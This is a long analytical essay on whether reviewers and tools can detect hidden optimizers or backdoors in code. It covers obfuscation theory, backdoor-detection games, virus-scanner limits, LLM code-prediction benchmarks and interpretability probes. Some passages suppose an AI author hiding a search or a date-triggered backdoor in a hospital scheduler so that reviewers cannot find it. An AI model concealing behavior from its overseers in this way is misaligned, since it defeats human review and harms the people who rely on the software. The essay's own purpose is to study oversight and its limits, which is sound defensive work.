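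Researchers can also build machines that halt only if a famous conjecture is false. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) explains that this works for any conjecture that a single counterexample would refute, provided a program can search for the counterexample step by step. In 2016 Yuri Matiyasevich, Stefan O'Rear and Scott Aaronson produced a machine with 744 states that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. Aaronson reported it at the time in *Three announcements*. bbchallenge lists two smaller versions, one with 120 states by Joseph Shunia from September 2026 and one with 95 states by Google DeepMind from October.

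*Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) notes that knowing *f*(744) would be enough, in principle, to decide the Riemann hypothesis by running the machine, but a proof came first. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). We therefore know that all of these machines run forever. As with the twin-prime program, the obstacle was missing mathematics, and running the machines for longer would never have told us the answer.

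A Turing machine with 748 states searches for a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of mathematics, and halts if it finds one. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF can't prove that this machine runs forever unless ZF is inconsistent. pron concludes from an earlier machine of this type that mathematics will never be powerful enough to determine what some short programs do. That goes too far, because stronger axioms could prove that the machine runs forever, though people would then have to trust those axioms. On a real computer, the search would also eventually run out of memory, and a program that schedules nurses wouldn't need to contain such a search.

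### Predicting an optimizer's result

A reviewer can sometimes predict how good an optimizer's output will be without being able to predict the output itself. Suppose program A plans a route for delivering 12 parcels on an ordinary street map by comparing every possible order and returning the one with the shortest route. The reviewer can tell from the code that no other order will be shorter, but can't tell which order the program will choose without doing much of the work of finding the shortest route.

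The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, for cases where you can predict the outcome of an agent's actions but not the actions themselves. In the usual example, you can't predict every move of a much stronger chess player, because if you could, you could play as well as they do. But you can still be confident that they will beat you. As a player improves, their exact moves tend to become harder for a weaker player to predict, while the result becomes easier to predict.

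This sort of prediction is very useful to a reviewer, but it requires knowing the objective and having reason to think the search is good at achieving it. Both are visible in program A. When an optimizer is hidden, the reviewer doesn't know its objective and so can't predict the result. Finding out what a search is for is therefore much more important than tracing which options it will consider.

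Knowing a program's objective also isn't enough to predict its exact output. A hospital's scheduler might find thousands of rosters that satisfy every rule and tie for the top score. Its choice among them could be arbitrary or serve some other goal. The hospital can quickly check that a roster covers every shift and gives nobody two in a row, even if finding such a roster was hard, but any of the tied rosters would pass that check.

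## Obfuscated programs

The programs that defeat a halting checker or a SAT solver are hard to analyze because of the problem inside them. An author can also obfuscate an easy program, which means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but its workings are hard to follow. Software companies have long obfuscated games and other products, often to stop customers from modifying them. Vitalik Buterin's *Obfuscation* (2026) compares their methods to the Caesar cipher because people regularly break them. Cryptographers want a proof that no efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm can undo the rewriting.

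### Black-box obfuscation

Ideally, having the text of an obfuscated program would be no more useful than being able to run it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper they first presented in 2001, turned this into three conditions on an obfuscator O:

1. O(*P*) computes the same function as *P*.
2. O(*P*) is at most polynomially longer and slower than *P*.
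3. If an efficient algorithm can answer a yes-or-no question about *P* by reading O(*P*), another efficient algorithm can do so almost as often just by running *P* on inputs of its choice.

An obfuscator that met all three conditions would hide every structural property that testing can't reveal. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator meets them for every program. Their argument starts with two programs that share a pair of long random secrets:

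```
def lock(x):
    return BETA if x == ALPHA else 0

def tester(program):
    return program(ALPHA) == BETA
```

The first program returns a secret value when given a secret password and 0 for every other input. Anyone who can only run it will almost certainly never guess the password, so they can't distinguish it from a program that always returns 0. The second program takes another program as input and checks whether it returns the secret value when given the password. (In the full proof, the second program stops the check after a time limit, in case the other program never finishes.) It returns True only if the program it is given contains both secrets.

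Someone who has the text of `lock` has such a program. The program still returns the right number for the password however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled its text, so the tester returns True. If the text came from a program that always returns 0, the tester returns False. Someone with the text can therefore tell which of the two programs it came from, which they couldn't do just by running the programs. Combining `lock` and the tester, with an added input that selects which one to run, gives a single program that no obfuscator can protect.

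The proof is harder for circuits, because a circuit has a fixed number of input bits, too few to hold its own description. Barak and colleagues solve this by processing the description one gate at a time, on encrypted values. The result still holds if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, or if the obfuscated program only approximately matches the original.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator hides everything about every program. This is less helpful to a reviewer than it sounds, because it leaves open whether an obfuscator could hide a search inside a nurse scheduler. They call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and a nurse scheduler has no reason to resemble it.

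### A scaled-down Rice's theorem

The same programs are relevant to whether reading a finite program is ever much better than testing it. Rice's theorem has no direct equivalent for circuits, because some nontrivial behavioral properties of circuits are easy to decide. For example, anyone can find out whether a circuit outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0 by running it once, without reading its text. Barak and colleagues therefore consider a scaled-down version of the theorem, which states that if an efficient algorithm can decide a behavioral property by reading a circuit, then another efficient algorithm can decide it knowing only the circuit's size and its outputs on chosen inputs.

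If this conjecture were true, a reviewer with a question about a program's behavior would never learn much more by reading the code than by running it. Barak and colleagues left the conjecture open, but they refuted a stronger version, in which the algorithms have to be right only about circuits from some agreed set. In their counterexample, the set contains the circuits that behave like one of their unobfuscatable programs, and the property is the value of one hidden bit. Anyone with the text of such a circuit can recover the original program and look up the bit, but a reviewer who can only run the circuit does hardly better than guessing. The refutation assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

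Proving the original conjecture would be very difficult, because it would also prove that P and NP differ. If P equaled NP, the conjecture would be false, because an efficient algorithm could read any circuit and determine whether some input makes it output 1. Testing can't determine this efficiently, because in tests a circuit that outputs 1 on a single random input out of 2^64 looks just like one that never does.

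### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal that their proof doesn't rule out. An indistinguishability obfuscator, or iO, satisfies the first two conditions, but the third becomes a comparison between programs. For every efficient test *T*, and any two circuits *C*₁ and *C*₂ that have the same size *k* and compute the same function, the obfuscator must ensure that

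abs( Pr[*T*(O(*C*₁)) = 1] − Pr[*T*(O(*C*₂)) = 1] ) ≤ *α*(*k*)

The test reads an obfuscated circuit and outputs 1 or 0. The probabilities are taken over the random choices of both the obfuscator and the test. The bound *α* is negligible, meaning that as *k* grows it eventually falls below 1/*k*, 1/*k*² and every other fixed power of 1/*k*. In practice an obfuscator has a separate security setting, *λ*. Raising *λ* makes *α* smaller but requires more computation.

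This definition is easy to satisfy if running time doesn't matter. The obfuscator can replace each circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits of equal size then become the same text, so the text can't reveal which one it came from. Finding that text by trying every circuit takes far too long, so researchers spent two decades looking for an efficient method. The first general candidate, from 2013, relied on an assumption that turned out to be insecure (Lu, Mazor and colleagues, 2026, *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*).

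Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proved that efficient iO exists for all polynomial-size circuits if four assumptions hold. In the 2021 conference version, two of these are versions of the claim that large systems of linear equations are hard to solve once random errors are added. The third is that a short random string can be stretched into a longer random-looking one even if each new bit depends on only a few of the old ones. The fourth concerns a problem about a type of mathematical group that cryptographers already use. The same three researchers later proved the result without one of the assumptions about equations.

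Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, but cryptographers had studied them long before anyone used them for iO. Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh (2026), in *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions*, point out that quantum attacks break the assumption about groups. Nobody has yet built a quantum-resistant iO scheme from well-studied assumptions. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) note that the current candidates based on lattices all need new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken.

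### Hiding a search

Suppose the delivery road has only eight houses. Program A, which tries every order, compares at most 40,320 routes, so an engineer could write it as a loop-free circuit with perhaps a few million gates. Program B, which looks the route up, needs a table of 256 rows. Its circuit is much smaller, but the engineer can add idle gates until the two sizes match. Both circuits return the same route for every set of parcels, so the iO guarantee applies.

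Suppose a company sells a tool that checks whether obfuscated circuits contain a search. It flags the obfuscated version of A 90% of the time and the obfuscated version of B 10% of the time. The difference of 0.8 is not negligible, so either the tool is too slow to count as efficient or the obfuscator isn't secure. With a secure obfuscator, any efficient tool that flags 90% of the obfuscated searches must also flag almost exactly 90% of the obfuscated tables. If a reviewer receives one of the two at random, no efficient tool can identify which it is with a probability above ½ + *α*/2. An efficient tool therefore can't reliably detect whether the circuit contains a search, or any other structural property that only one of the two circuits has.

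Timing the programs doesn't help either. A reviewer could normally identify A because it runs much slower than B. But measuring a circuit's length or running time is an efficient test, so the obfuscated versions can't differ noticeably in length or running time.

This limit does not depend on undecidability. An eight-house circuit has only 256 possible inputs, so the reviewer can quickly learn everything it does and still be unable to tell whether it searches. Better algorithms wouldn't necessarily help. Lu and colleagues explain that if every problem in NP could be solved efficiently, an efficient obfuscator could find the alphabetically first of the smallest circuits equivalent to any given one. A reviewer could then quickly determine whether a circuit ever makes a detour, but the obfuscator would turn the search and the table into the same text.

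It is debatable whether the obfuscated version of A still contains an optimizer. If A and B become the same text, then either both obfuscated programs contain one or neither does, whatever the engineer wrote. An efficient obfuscator produces different texts for A and B, and one of them may still compare routes in scrambled form, but nobody could feasibly check.

A reviewer who already knows the program's complete behavior loses very little to obfuscation. The guarantee covers only programs with identical outputs, and those send the hospital's van on identical routes. The difference between A and B mattered earlier partly because somebody might update the map inside A, but nobody could find the map in an obfuscated circuit. The reviewer loses much more on a road with 64 houses, where testing every input would take centuries. There, the reviewer would want to know how the program works mainly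 as evidence of what it will do on untested inputs, and obfuscation takes that evidence away.

*How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) for Turing machines, which accept inputs of any length. This form hides which of two machines was obfuscated if their equivalence has a proof in Cook's theory PV, a formal system.

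### Catching the bad input when it arrives

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an author can also hide a rare behavior so well that no efficient inspection will detect it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) therefore considers an easier task, in which the defender only has to flag the input that triggers the hidden behavior when it arrives, instead of judging the program in advance.

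Suppose a hospital program approves or refuses nurses' requests to swap shifts, and a tampered version gives the wrong answer to one particular request. The defender has the program's full text and sees each request as it comes in. Christiano and colleagues model this as a game about programs that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an honest program *f* from an agreed class, along with a probability distribution over inputs.
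2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a tampered program *f\** from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger, but the probability that it disagrees on a random input must be at most *ε*.
4. A coin toss determines whether the defender gets *f* with a fresh random input or *f\** with the trigger. The defender may run the program on more random inputs, and must then accept or reject.

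The order of the first two steps matters. Suppose the class contains only programs that return yes for exactly one input. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing *f*, it could choose an *f* that returns yes only for the trigger and an *f\** that returns yes only for some other random input. Whether given *f* or *f\**, the defender would see a program that returns yes for one random input, together with an unrelated input, and could only guess which program it had.

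The defender also benefits because the trigger is random. An AI that hid a behavior in a scheduler would probably choose its own trigger, such as a date, and Christiano and colleagues accept that this would make an undetectable backdoor too easy to insert. Their results apply more naturally to an attacker who cannot choose the trigger.

How often the defender can win depends on how varied the class is. The usual measure is its VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which programs in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "approve if the nurse has worked fewer than *t* hours" have VC dimension 1. They can give either answer to one request, but they can't refuse a nurse with 20 hours while approving one with 30. If computing time is unlimited, the best confidence that a defender can guarantee is

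max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC × *ε*) )

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an *ε* of one in a million, the product is 10^(−3), so the defender's failure rate is of that order. The constant can matter, though. The method in the proof guarantees a failure rate of at most about 1.5% for these numbers.

That method is to learn what a normal program would do. The defender runs the program on about 200,000 random inputs, few enough that all of them probably miss the places where *f\** differs from *f*. A learning algorithm then uses the program's answers to predict the answer for the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects if most of the predictions disagree with the program. The method works because a program that differs from an honest one in so few places must be unusual for its class. But if the class can produce every pattern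 of answers on 1,000 inputs, and only those inputs come up, then changing one answer yields another normal program. The defender can't detect that change, which is why the bound gets worse as the VC dimension rises.

The general version of this learning algorithm takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a class has an efficient defender if an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly correct rule for it from random examples. The converse is false, at least if programs can consult a shared source of random answers. Their counterexample is a class of random-looking programs that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of these programs disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid *f\** to choose.

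The result for polynomial-size circuits is much worse for the defender. If one-way functions and efficient iO exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when the tampered circuit differs from the honest one on a single input and the defender has both the complete circuit and that input. The difficulty is purely computational. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially while *ε* can be as small as 2^(−*n*) for *n* input bits.

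Decision trees are at the other extreme. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf labeled yes or no. If all inputs are equally likely and the tree has polynomially many leaves, the defender only needs to run the tree once and reject if the input reaches a leaf that is too deep.

A leaf reached after *d* questions receives a fraction 2^(−*d*) of all inputs. Suppose the trigger reaches depth *d*₁ in the honest tree and *d*₂ in the tampered one. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, and these make up at least 2^(−(*d*₁ + *d*₂)) of all inputs. If *ε* is 2^(−60), at least one of the two depths must be 30 or more. In an honest tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching that depth, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the tampered tree.

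Ordinary software is closer to general circuits than to small decision trees. There may be useful classes in between, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defender exists for circuits of logarithmic depth.

### How practical iO is

An algorithm can be efficient in theory and still be too slow to use. Buterin estimates that the most conservative iO schemes have a running time above *λ*^10, where *λ* is usually 100 or 120. With *λ* at 100, that is at least 10^20 steps, or about 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. Buterin expects an actual run to take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

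Diamond iO, a newer scheme, saves time by relying on less-tested assumptions. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) estimates that the scheme speeds up one step, previously a major bottleneck, by a factor of at least 2^118, or more than 10^35. That step now takes less than 10^(−31)% of the estimated running time, but the other steps are still too slow. Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (July 2026) calls the running time "planetary" instead of galactic, but still infeasible.

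Obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file, according to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter about an interview with the Machina iO team at the Ethereum Foundation. Four bits allow only 16 inputs, so a reviewer could write out the full table of inputs and outputs by hand. The team's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, set a target of obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits by the third quarter of 2026, and listed the work as 10% complete. That target matters for review because 64 bits is roughly where trying every input stops being possible. *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) describes the missing pieces as technically concrete, provided that the scheme's assumptions hold.

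Other researchers have given up some of the theoretical guarantees. *HardCODE* (Saha, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) obfuscates a small benchmark circuit with little overhead, but its method requires a tamper-proof device that stores a secret key. A reviewer would presumably notice if a program needed such a device. Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part III)* discusses a family of schemes that have no proof linking their security to a known hard problem. Their designers hope that repeated attack and repair will make the schemes trustworthy, as happened with hash functions over about three decades, and that AI will shorten the process to a few years.

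Programs obfuscated with current methods are conspicuously large, but nobody has proved that they must be. At Eurocrypt in May 2026, Lu and colleagues presented the first lower bound on how much iO must enlarge a circuit. Unless NP is easy, an efficient obfuscator for circuits with several outputs must sometimes add on the order of *s*/log *s* gates to a circuit of *s* gates. For a million gates, that is about 50,000 times some constant, which a reviewer would hardly notice. Known theoretical constructions already achieve a length of about 2*s* plus a term that doesn't depend on *s*, although that term can be enormous.

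### Rejecting code that nobody can read

Even if iO became practical, its output would be a huge mass of gates without names or comments, and the hospital could refuse to accept it. The theorems apply to someone who has to determine what is inside such a program. In the negative result about circuits, even the attacker's honest program is obfuscated, so a defender who refused all obfuscated code would never let the tampered version through, but would also wrongly reject the honest one.

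This is a good reply to deliberate obfuscation, but ordinary code can be unreadable too. Barak and colleagues remark that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs", and that programmers have to work hard to prevent it. A hospital's existing software may well include old code that nobody there understands and libraries that came without their source. If the hospital refused everything its reviewers couldn't follow, it might have to switch off systems it depends on. Kerner's survey of engineers suggests that reviewers make exceptions in practice.

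A hostile author can therefore hide an optimizer without iO, by writing code that takes more effort to understand than the reviewer can give it. Such code is easy to mistake for messy code written in good faith. The theorems about iO don't apply to it, so a more patient reviewer or a better tool might still find the optimizer.

Insisting on readable code is more realistic with an AI author than with a human, who would take longer to rewrite several thousand lines and might resent being asked. It works less well when the useful part of a program is a large table of learned numbers, which may have no readable version.

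The hospital's choice of rule also matters. Barak and colleagues reproduce the winner of a 1998 contest for obfuscated code, a Morse code translator that looks like a block of random punctuation. A reviewer who rejects only code that looks obfuscated would reject this program immediately but would approve a tidy program with a misleading variable name. To catch the tidy program, the reviewer has to approve only code they understand, and has to be right that they understand it.

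## What reviewers and analysis tools find in practice

Computer viruses are the oldest example of people searching other people's programs for something unwanted. Theory was discouraging from the start. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Three years earlier, Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, had proved that no program can tell viruses from all other programs without error. Suppose `is_virus` were such a detector. Then someone could write this:

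```
def cv():
    if not is_virus(TEXT_OF_CV):
        infect_another_program()
```

As in the halting proof, this program does the opposite of whatever the detector predicts, so the detector is always wrong about it.

Cohen's definition of a virus also includes some programs that people want. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus. So does a program that asks permission to compress other programs and attach itself to them. Cohen thought this could save more than half of the space they take up. Even a perfect virus detector would therefore not identify which programs are harmful. A perfect optimizer detector would have the same problem, because it would flag every decent program for scheduling nurses' shifts.

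### Viruses that no detector recognizes perfectly

David Chess and Steve White proved in 2000 that there is a virus that no detector recognizes perfectly, as 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) explains. This is a stronger result than Cohen's, which uses a different program for each detector. Chess and White's virus is a family of programs that produce one another. Each program contains a subroutine, which it runs on its own text. If the subroutine returns True, the program stops. Otherwise the program spreads, and it can replace the subroutine with random code when it does.

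For any detector, there is a program of this form that runs the detector on itself. If the detector flags the program, the program stops and isn't a virus of any kind. If the detector clears it, the program spreads, so the detector is wrong either way. But a scanner could flag every program of this form. Its false alarms would be programs that examine themselves and then stop, which hardly anyone needs.

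In 2003 Spinellis showed that perfect detection can be impractical even for a known virus of limited length. His virus carries a logical formula and a counter. Each new copy uses the counter's binary digits as true or false values for the formula's variables, records whether any values so far have made the formula true, and adds one to the counter. With the formula "(*x*₀ or *x*₁) and not *x*₀", the third combination makes the formula true, and every later copy is marked "satisfied".

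Suppose a detector receives a program with the same copying code, a counter at its final value and the mark "satisfied". This program descends from the original virus only if some combination of values makes the formula true. A fast detector that was never wrong could therefore solve SAT, the satisfiability problem, quickly. Spinellis points out that a scanner could ignore the mark and the counter and, in one pass through the file, flag anything that contains the copying code. Users would probably tolerate the few false alarms.

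### What virus scanners catch

Cohen noted in 1984 that particular viruses can still be easy to find. His example virus wrote 1234567 at the start of every program it infected, so a computer could refuse to run any program that began that way. An attacker who knew about the check could switch to 123456, and the defender would then have to update the check. Antivirus companies sell such updates, although their products now also use many other signals.

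These products work well on common threats. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) ran 20 consumer products against 10,000 recent and widespread malicious files. On average, they protected the computer from 99.79% of the files, and the worst product managed 99.09%. Each product also raised between 2 and 54 false alarms on a set of clean files. (The report doesn't give the size of that set, so these counts can't be converted into rates.)

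A code reviewer can't expect to match the 99.79% protection rate by reading alone. When the products scanned the files without an internet connection, they detected 91.2% on average, and the weakest detected only 56.1%. With a connection, which gives many products access to their makers' latest information, the average rose to 96.8%. The products provided the rest of the protection by letting the remaining files run and stopping or reversing the changes they made. A hospital could also run a scheduler in isolation and watch it, but an unwanted objective might only make some rosters slightly worse, which is harder to notice than encrypted files.

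Scanners do less well on malicious files that are unfamiliar or built to escape them. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on files collected over 52 weeks and tested it on 606,000 files from the next 12 weeks, half of them malicious. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless files, it caught 94.48% of the malicious ones. They also collected 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products had flagged at first. The classifier scored a random malicious file from the ordinary test set as more dangerous than a random harmless file 99.7% of the time. For the files that had escaped detection, this fell to 95.4%, so it got the order wrong about 15 times as often.

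Joyce and colleagues could recognize those 6,315 files only because antivirus products flagged them at least a month later. They labeled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products eventually detected it, and harmless if none did. Malware that no product ever detected would count as harmless, and the measured detection rates would not include it.

Antivirus work continued after Cohen's theorem partly because a virus has to spread. Its victims provide samples, and a company that has analyzed one infection can protect others from it. An optimizer hidden in one hospital's scheduler might exist in a single copy that nobody ever reports. A scanner that looks for known examples would then have nothing to compare it with.

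### Static analyzers and human reviewers

The problem with tools for finding ordinary programming errors is closer to the hospital's, because many errors are specific to one program. A static analyzer examines code without running it, usually by looking for suspicious patterns. In 2018 Andrew Habib and Michael Pradel ran three widely used analyzers on versions of 15 Java projects that contained 594 known bugs. Together, the analyzers found 27, or 4.5%. Most of the bugs they missed involved what the program was supposed to do and matched no general pattern of bad code. An optimizer with a slightly wrong objective would probably be missed for the same reason, since nothing about `min(options, key=score)` looks suspicious unless the reviewer knows what the score should be.

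Human reviewers can know what a program is for, but they miss a lot too. Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security flaws, in an experiment published in 2013. None found every confirmed flaw, and the more experienced developers weren't reliably more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more that didn't exist.

Neither experiment included modern AI tools or a search for an optimizer. But their results suggest that passing an ordinary review is fairly weak evidence that code contains nothing unwanted, even when the program is small and the reviewer knows what kind of flaw to look for.

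### Predicting what code will do

Language models can read far more code than people can, and they can take a program's purpose into account. Researchers often test whether a model understands a program by giving it the code and an input and asking for the output. A reviewer could run the program to get that output, but a model that can't predict it is unlikely to be reliable about inputs nobody has tried.

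Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, built 400 test cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Each case has a shorter and a longer run of the same program. The models had to predict the final output of both runs, and the values of certain variables during and just after a loop in the longer one. They couldn't execute any code. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, with extended reasoning and with minimal reasoning:

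| Question | Extended reasoning | Minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the shorter run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Output of the longer run | 77.0% | 32.5% |
| Variables during the loop | 65.5% | 7.5% |
| Variables just after the loop | 63.5% | 11.8% |

The longer runs also use different values and take different paths through the code, so length may not be the only reason they are harder. Still, the drop is large for a model that would look nearly perfect on short examples.

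One of the programs was an optimizer. It uses the network simplex method, which repeatedly improves a plan until it finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with extended reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions about this program correctly, and the other six model configurations answered none correctly. Chen and colleagues caution that one routine can't represent library code in general. Still, the result fits Vingean uncertainty, since a model that got all 120 questions wrong might still have correctly predicted that the final plan would be the cheapest one.

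A model's accuracy on a standard test can also overstate its accuracy on other inputs. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, took 684 short Python functions from a well-known benchmark and made ten altered inputs for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly predicted 99% of the original outputs but only 80% of the new ones, and it got every input right for 56% of the functions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99% and got every input right for 97% of the functions. Not all language models have this weakness, but a reviewer who relied on the benchmark score couldn't have told which of these two did.

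All three leading models in that study did worse on inputs that made the program fail with an error. Gemini 3 Pro identified the correct error in 49% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 15%. Spiess and colleagues suggest that models may tend to supply a plausible output because the question asks for one. This matters for review because unwanted behavior is most likely to have escaped testing on unusual inputs.

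Language models are surprisingly good at predicting whether programs finish. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested them on 2,328 C programs from an annual competition for verification tools. A model gets 2 points for correctly answering that a program always finishes, but loses 32 for giving that answer when the program can run forever. Sultan and colleagues asked each model for a verdict ten times and recorded "unknown" if the verdicts conflicted. Scored this way, OpenAI's GPT-5 would have come second in the competition, behind a specialized tool called PROTON.

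GPT-5 was much worse at justifying its answers. When it correctly answered that a program could run forever, it gave a valid description of the endless run only 41% of the time. The competition's complicated format may have been part of the problem. On 40 short programs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time in that format, and 87% of the time when it only had to give the condition on the inputs that makes the program run forever. A correct verdict without a valid explanation is less useful to a hospital, because its staff would have to trust the model.

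*CWM* (2025) describes a language model that Meta trained on records of running programs, and reports a test of whether models can tell if a program terminates. On a set of competition programs translated into Python, two models with reasoning each scored about 94% on the first attempt. The researchers had expected the test to be especially hard because the halting problem is undecidable, but competition programs are only a small and fairly natural selection from all possible programs.

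### Comparing two programs

A hospital that already has a trusted scheduler could ask a model whether a new version behaves the same. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of comparison using 418 short Python programs, changed by one to five automatic edits. Some edits preserved behavior (renaming a variable, for example), while others changed it (swapping "and" with "or"). Alibaba's Qwen3-235B correctly judged whether the two versions were equivalent in 99.69% of 4,500 pairs.

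Models could correctly judge whether two programs were equivalent without being able to identify what had changed. Mistral Small was right about equivalence 94.71% of the time, but when the programs weren't equivalent, it identified the type of edit responsible only 54.44% of the time. The best model at identifying the edit type was right 97.07% of the time. Reconstructing the whole series of edits was much harder. The best model did so for 39.27% of pairs, and no model exceeded 1.11% when there were five edits.

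Programs that people write independently are harder to compare than edited copies. Sun, Gheyi and Assunção (2026) tested language models on solutions to programming contests in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*. When judging whether two programs were equivalent, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 97% of the time on a set of small edited programs, but 80% to 93% of the time on human-written solutions in the same language. As the problems got harder, it became more likely to judge programs equivalent when they weren't. Sun and colleagues tried newer models only on 81 difficult cases, so current models may do better than this.

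Some of the weaker models' scores are almost meaningless because the models nearly always gave the same answer. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B called almost every pair equivalent, so it judged about 98% of the equivalent pairs correctly and about 5% of the others. A reviewer therefore needs separate figures for misses and false alarms.

Both experiments probably test an easier task than the hospital's. In SCRBench, every changed program fails at least one of its tests. Sun and colleagues label two solutions equivalent if both pass all the contest's tests. A scheduler that misbehaved on one date in the next decade could pass every test, in which case SCRBench would exclude it and Sun and colleagues would label it equivalent to one that never misbehaves. A reviewer could therefore be highly accurate on either set and still miss the kind of change the hospital is worried about.

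### Recognizing which algorithm a program uses

Researchers have also tried to identify a program's method, which is closer to looking for an optimizer. Around 2010, Ahmad Taherkhani and colleagues built tools to recognize five sorting algorithms in students' code. The tools used features such as nested loops, subroutines that call themselves, and the roles that variables play, for example holding the best value found so far. The variable `best` has that role in `a2`, the rewritten version of program A, so a tool that checked for this role might detect the search even though the code never uses `min`.

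Variables with this role are common. Selection sort, one of the five algorithms, repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item and moves it to the front, using a variable to keep track of the smallest item found so far. That variable's role would look much the same in the code as the role of `best` in `a2`, but few people would call selection sort a dangerous optimizer. The tool would still need some way to decide which searches matter.

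Neural networks can handle many more categories. In 2016 Lili Mou and colleagues trained one on students' solutions to 104 programming problems, and it matched 94% of new programs to the right problem. This kind of classifier sorts programs by task rather than by method. If it classified programs A, B and C correctly, it would put them in the same category because they all solve the delivery problem, even though only A compares routes.

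In both projects, the researchers chose the categories in advance and had labeled examples of each. This approach would suit a reviewer looking for standard search algorithms in a large program, but an unwanted search that an AI had mixed into the rest of its code might resemble none of the examples.

### Planning inside trained networks

The closest thing to a successful search for a hidden optimizer comes from interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work internally. Much of this research uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Planning ahead is very useful because the player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

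In 2019 researchers at DeepMind trained a network to play Sokoban without giving it any planning procedure. It solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute before its first move, which suggested that it had learned to plan. But the network was a large collection of numbers, none of them labeled as part of a plan.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) used probes to look for the network's plan. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that predicts a particular fact from the network's internal values. The researchers guessed which facts a plan might contain, such as the direction each box would move next, and fitted a probe for each fact.

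A probe can read information that the network never uses. The researchers therefore altered the network's internal values so that a probe would read a different direction, and checked whether the network's behavior changed to match. It clearly did for the probe that reads the boxes' directions. The effect was milder for the probe that reads the player's own directions, and small for most of the others. Without this test, some of what those other probes read might have looked like part of the plan.

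In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues fitted probes for each square of the board and used them to watch plans form over several steps of computation. When they inserted part of a different plan, the network often followed it. The same year, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism. Certain groups of internal values represent pushing a box in a particular direction from each square. The network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and lets an alternative take over. This process comes close to the field's definition of an optimizer, although the network doesn't keep a list of complete plans with a score for each.

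These results show that a learned search can sometimes be found. But the researchers already knew the rules of the game and what the training had rewarded. They also had behavioral evidence that the network planned, and a good guess that its plan would be laid out like the board. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar program for an unwanted optimizer might know none of this. If every probe failed, they couldn't tell whether the program had no plan or they had looked for the wrong facts.

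### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms if hidden optimizers are rare. If 1 program in 10,000 contains one, and a hospital uses a detector that is right 99% of the time whether or not a program has one, only about 1 in 100 flagged programs would contain an optimizer.

Out of a million programs, 100 contain a hidden optimizer and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 programs, which is 9,999 false alarms. So only 99 of 10,098 alarms are true, or about 1 in 100. In general, if a fraction *p* of programs contain a hidden optimizer, and the detector flags a fraction *d* of those and a fraction *f* of the rest, then

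P(hidden optimizer | alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

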